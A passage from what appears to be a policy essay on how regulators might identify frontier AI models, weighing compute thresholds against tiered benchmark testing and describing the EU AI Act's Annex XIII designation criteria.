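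Under a law using the last of these, regulators could still get early notice of the largest training runs from the compute test, and rely on benchmarks to find capable models trained with less compute. Every developer below the threshold would have to do some testing, though with the tiered method most could stop after one poor result.

The EU already has a looser version of this in the mixed criteria that the Commission weighs when deciding whether to designate a model. Annex XIII of the AI Act lets it use cost, training time or energy consumption as evidence of compute. There is no formula, so the Commission can respond to an unusual model, but a company cannot easily predict the decision. The small company also doesn't have to send the Commission its benchmark scores, so the AI Office might well learn about its model from the news.
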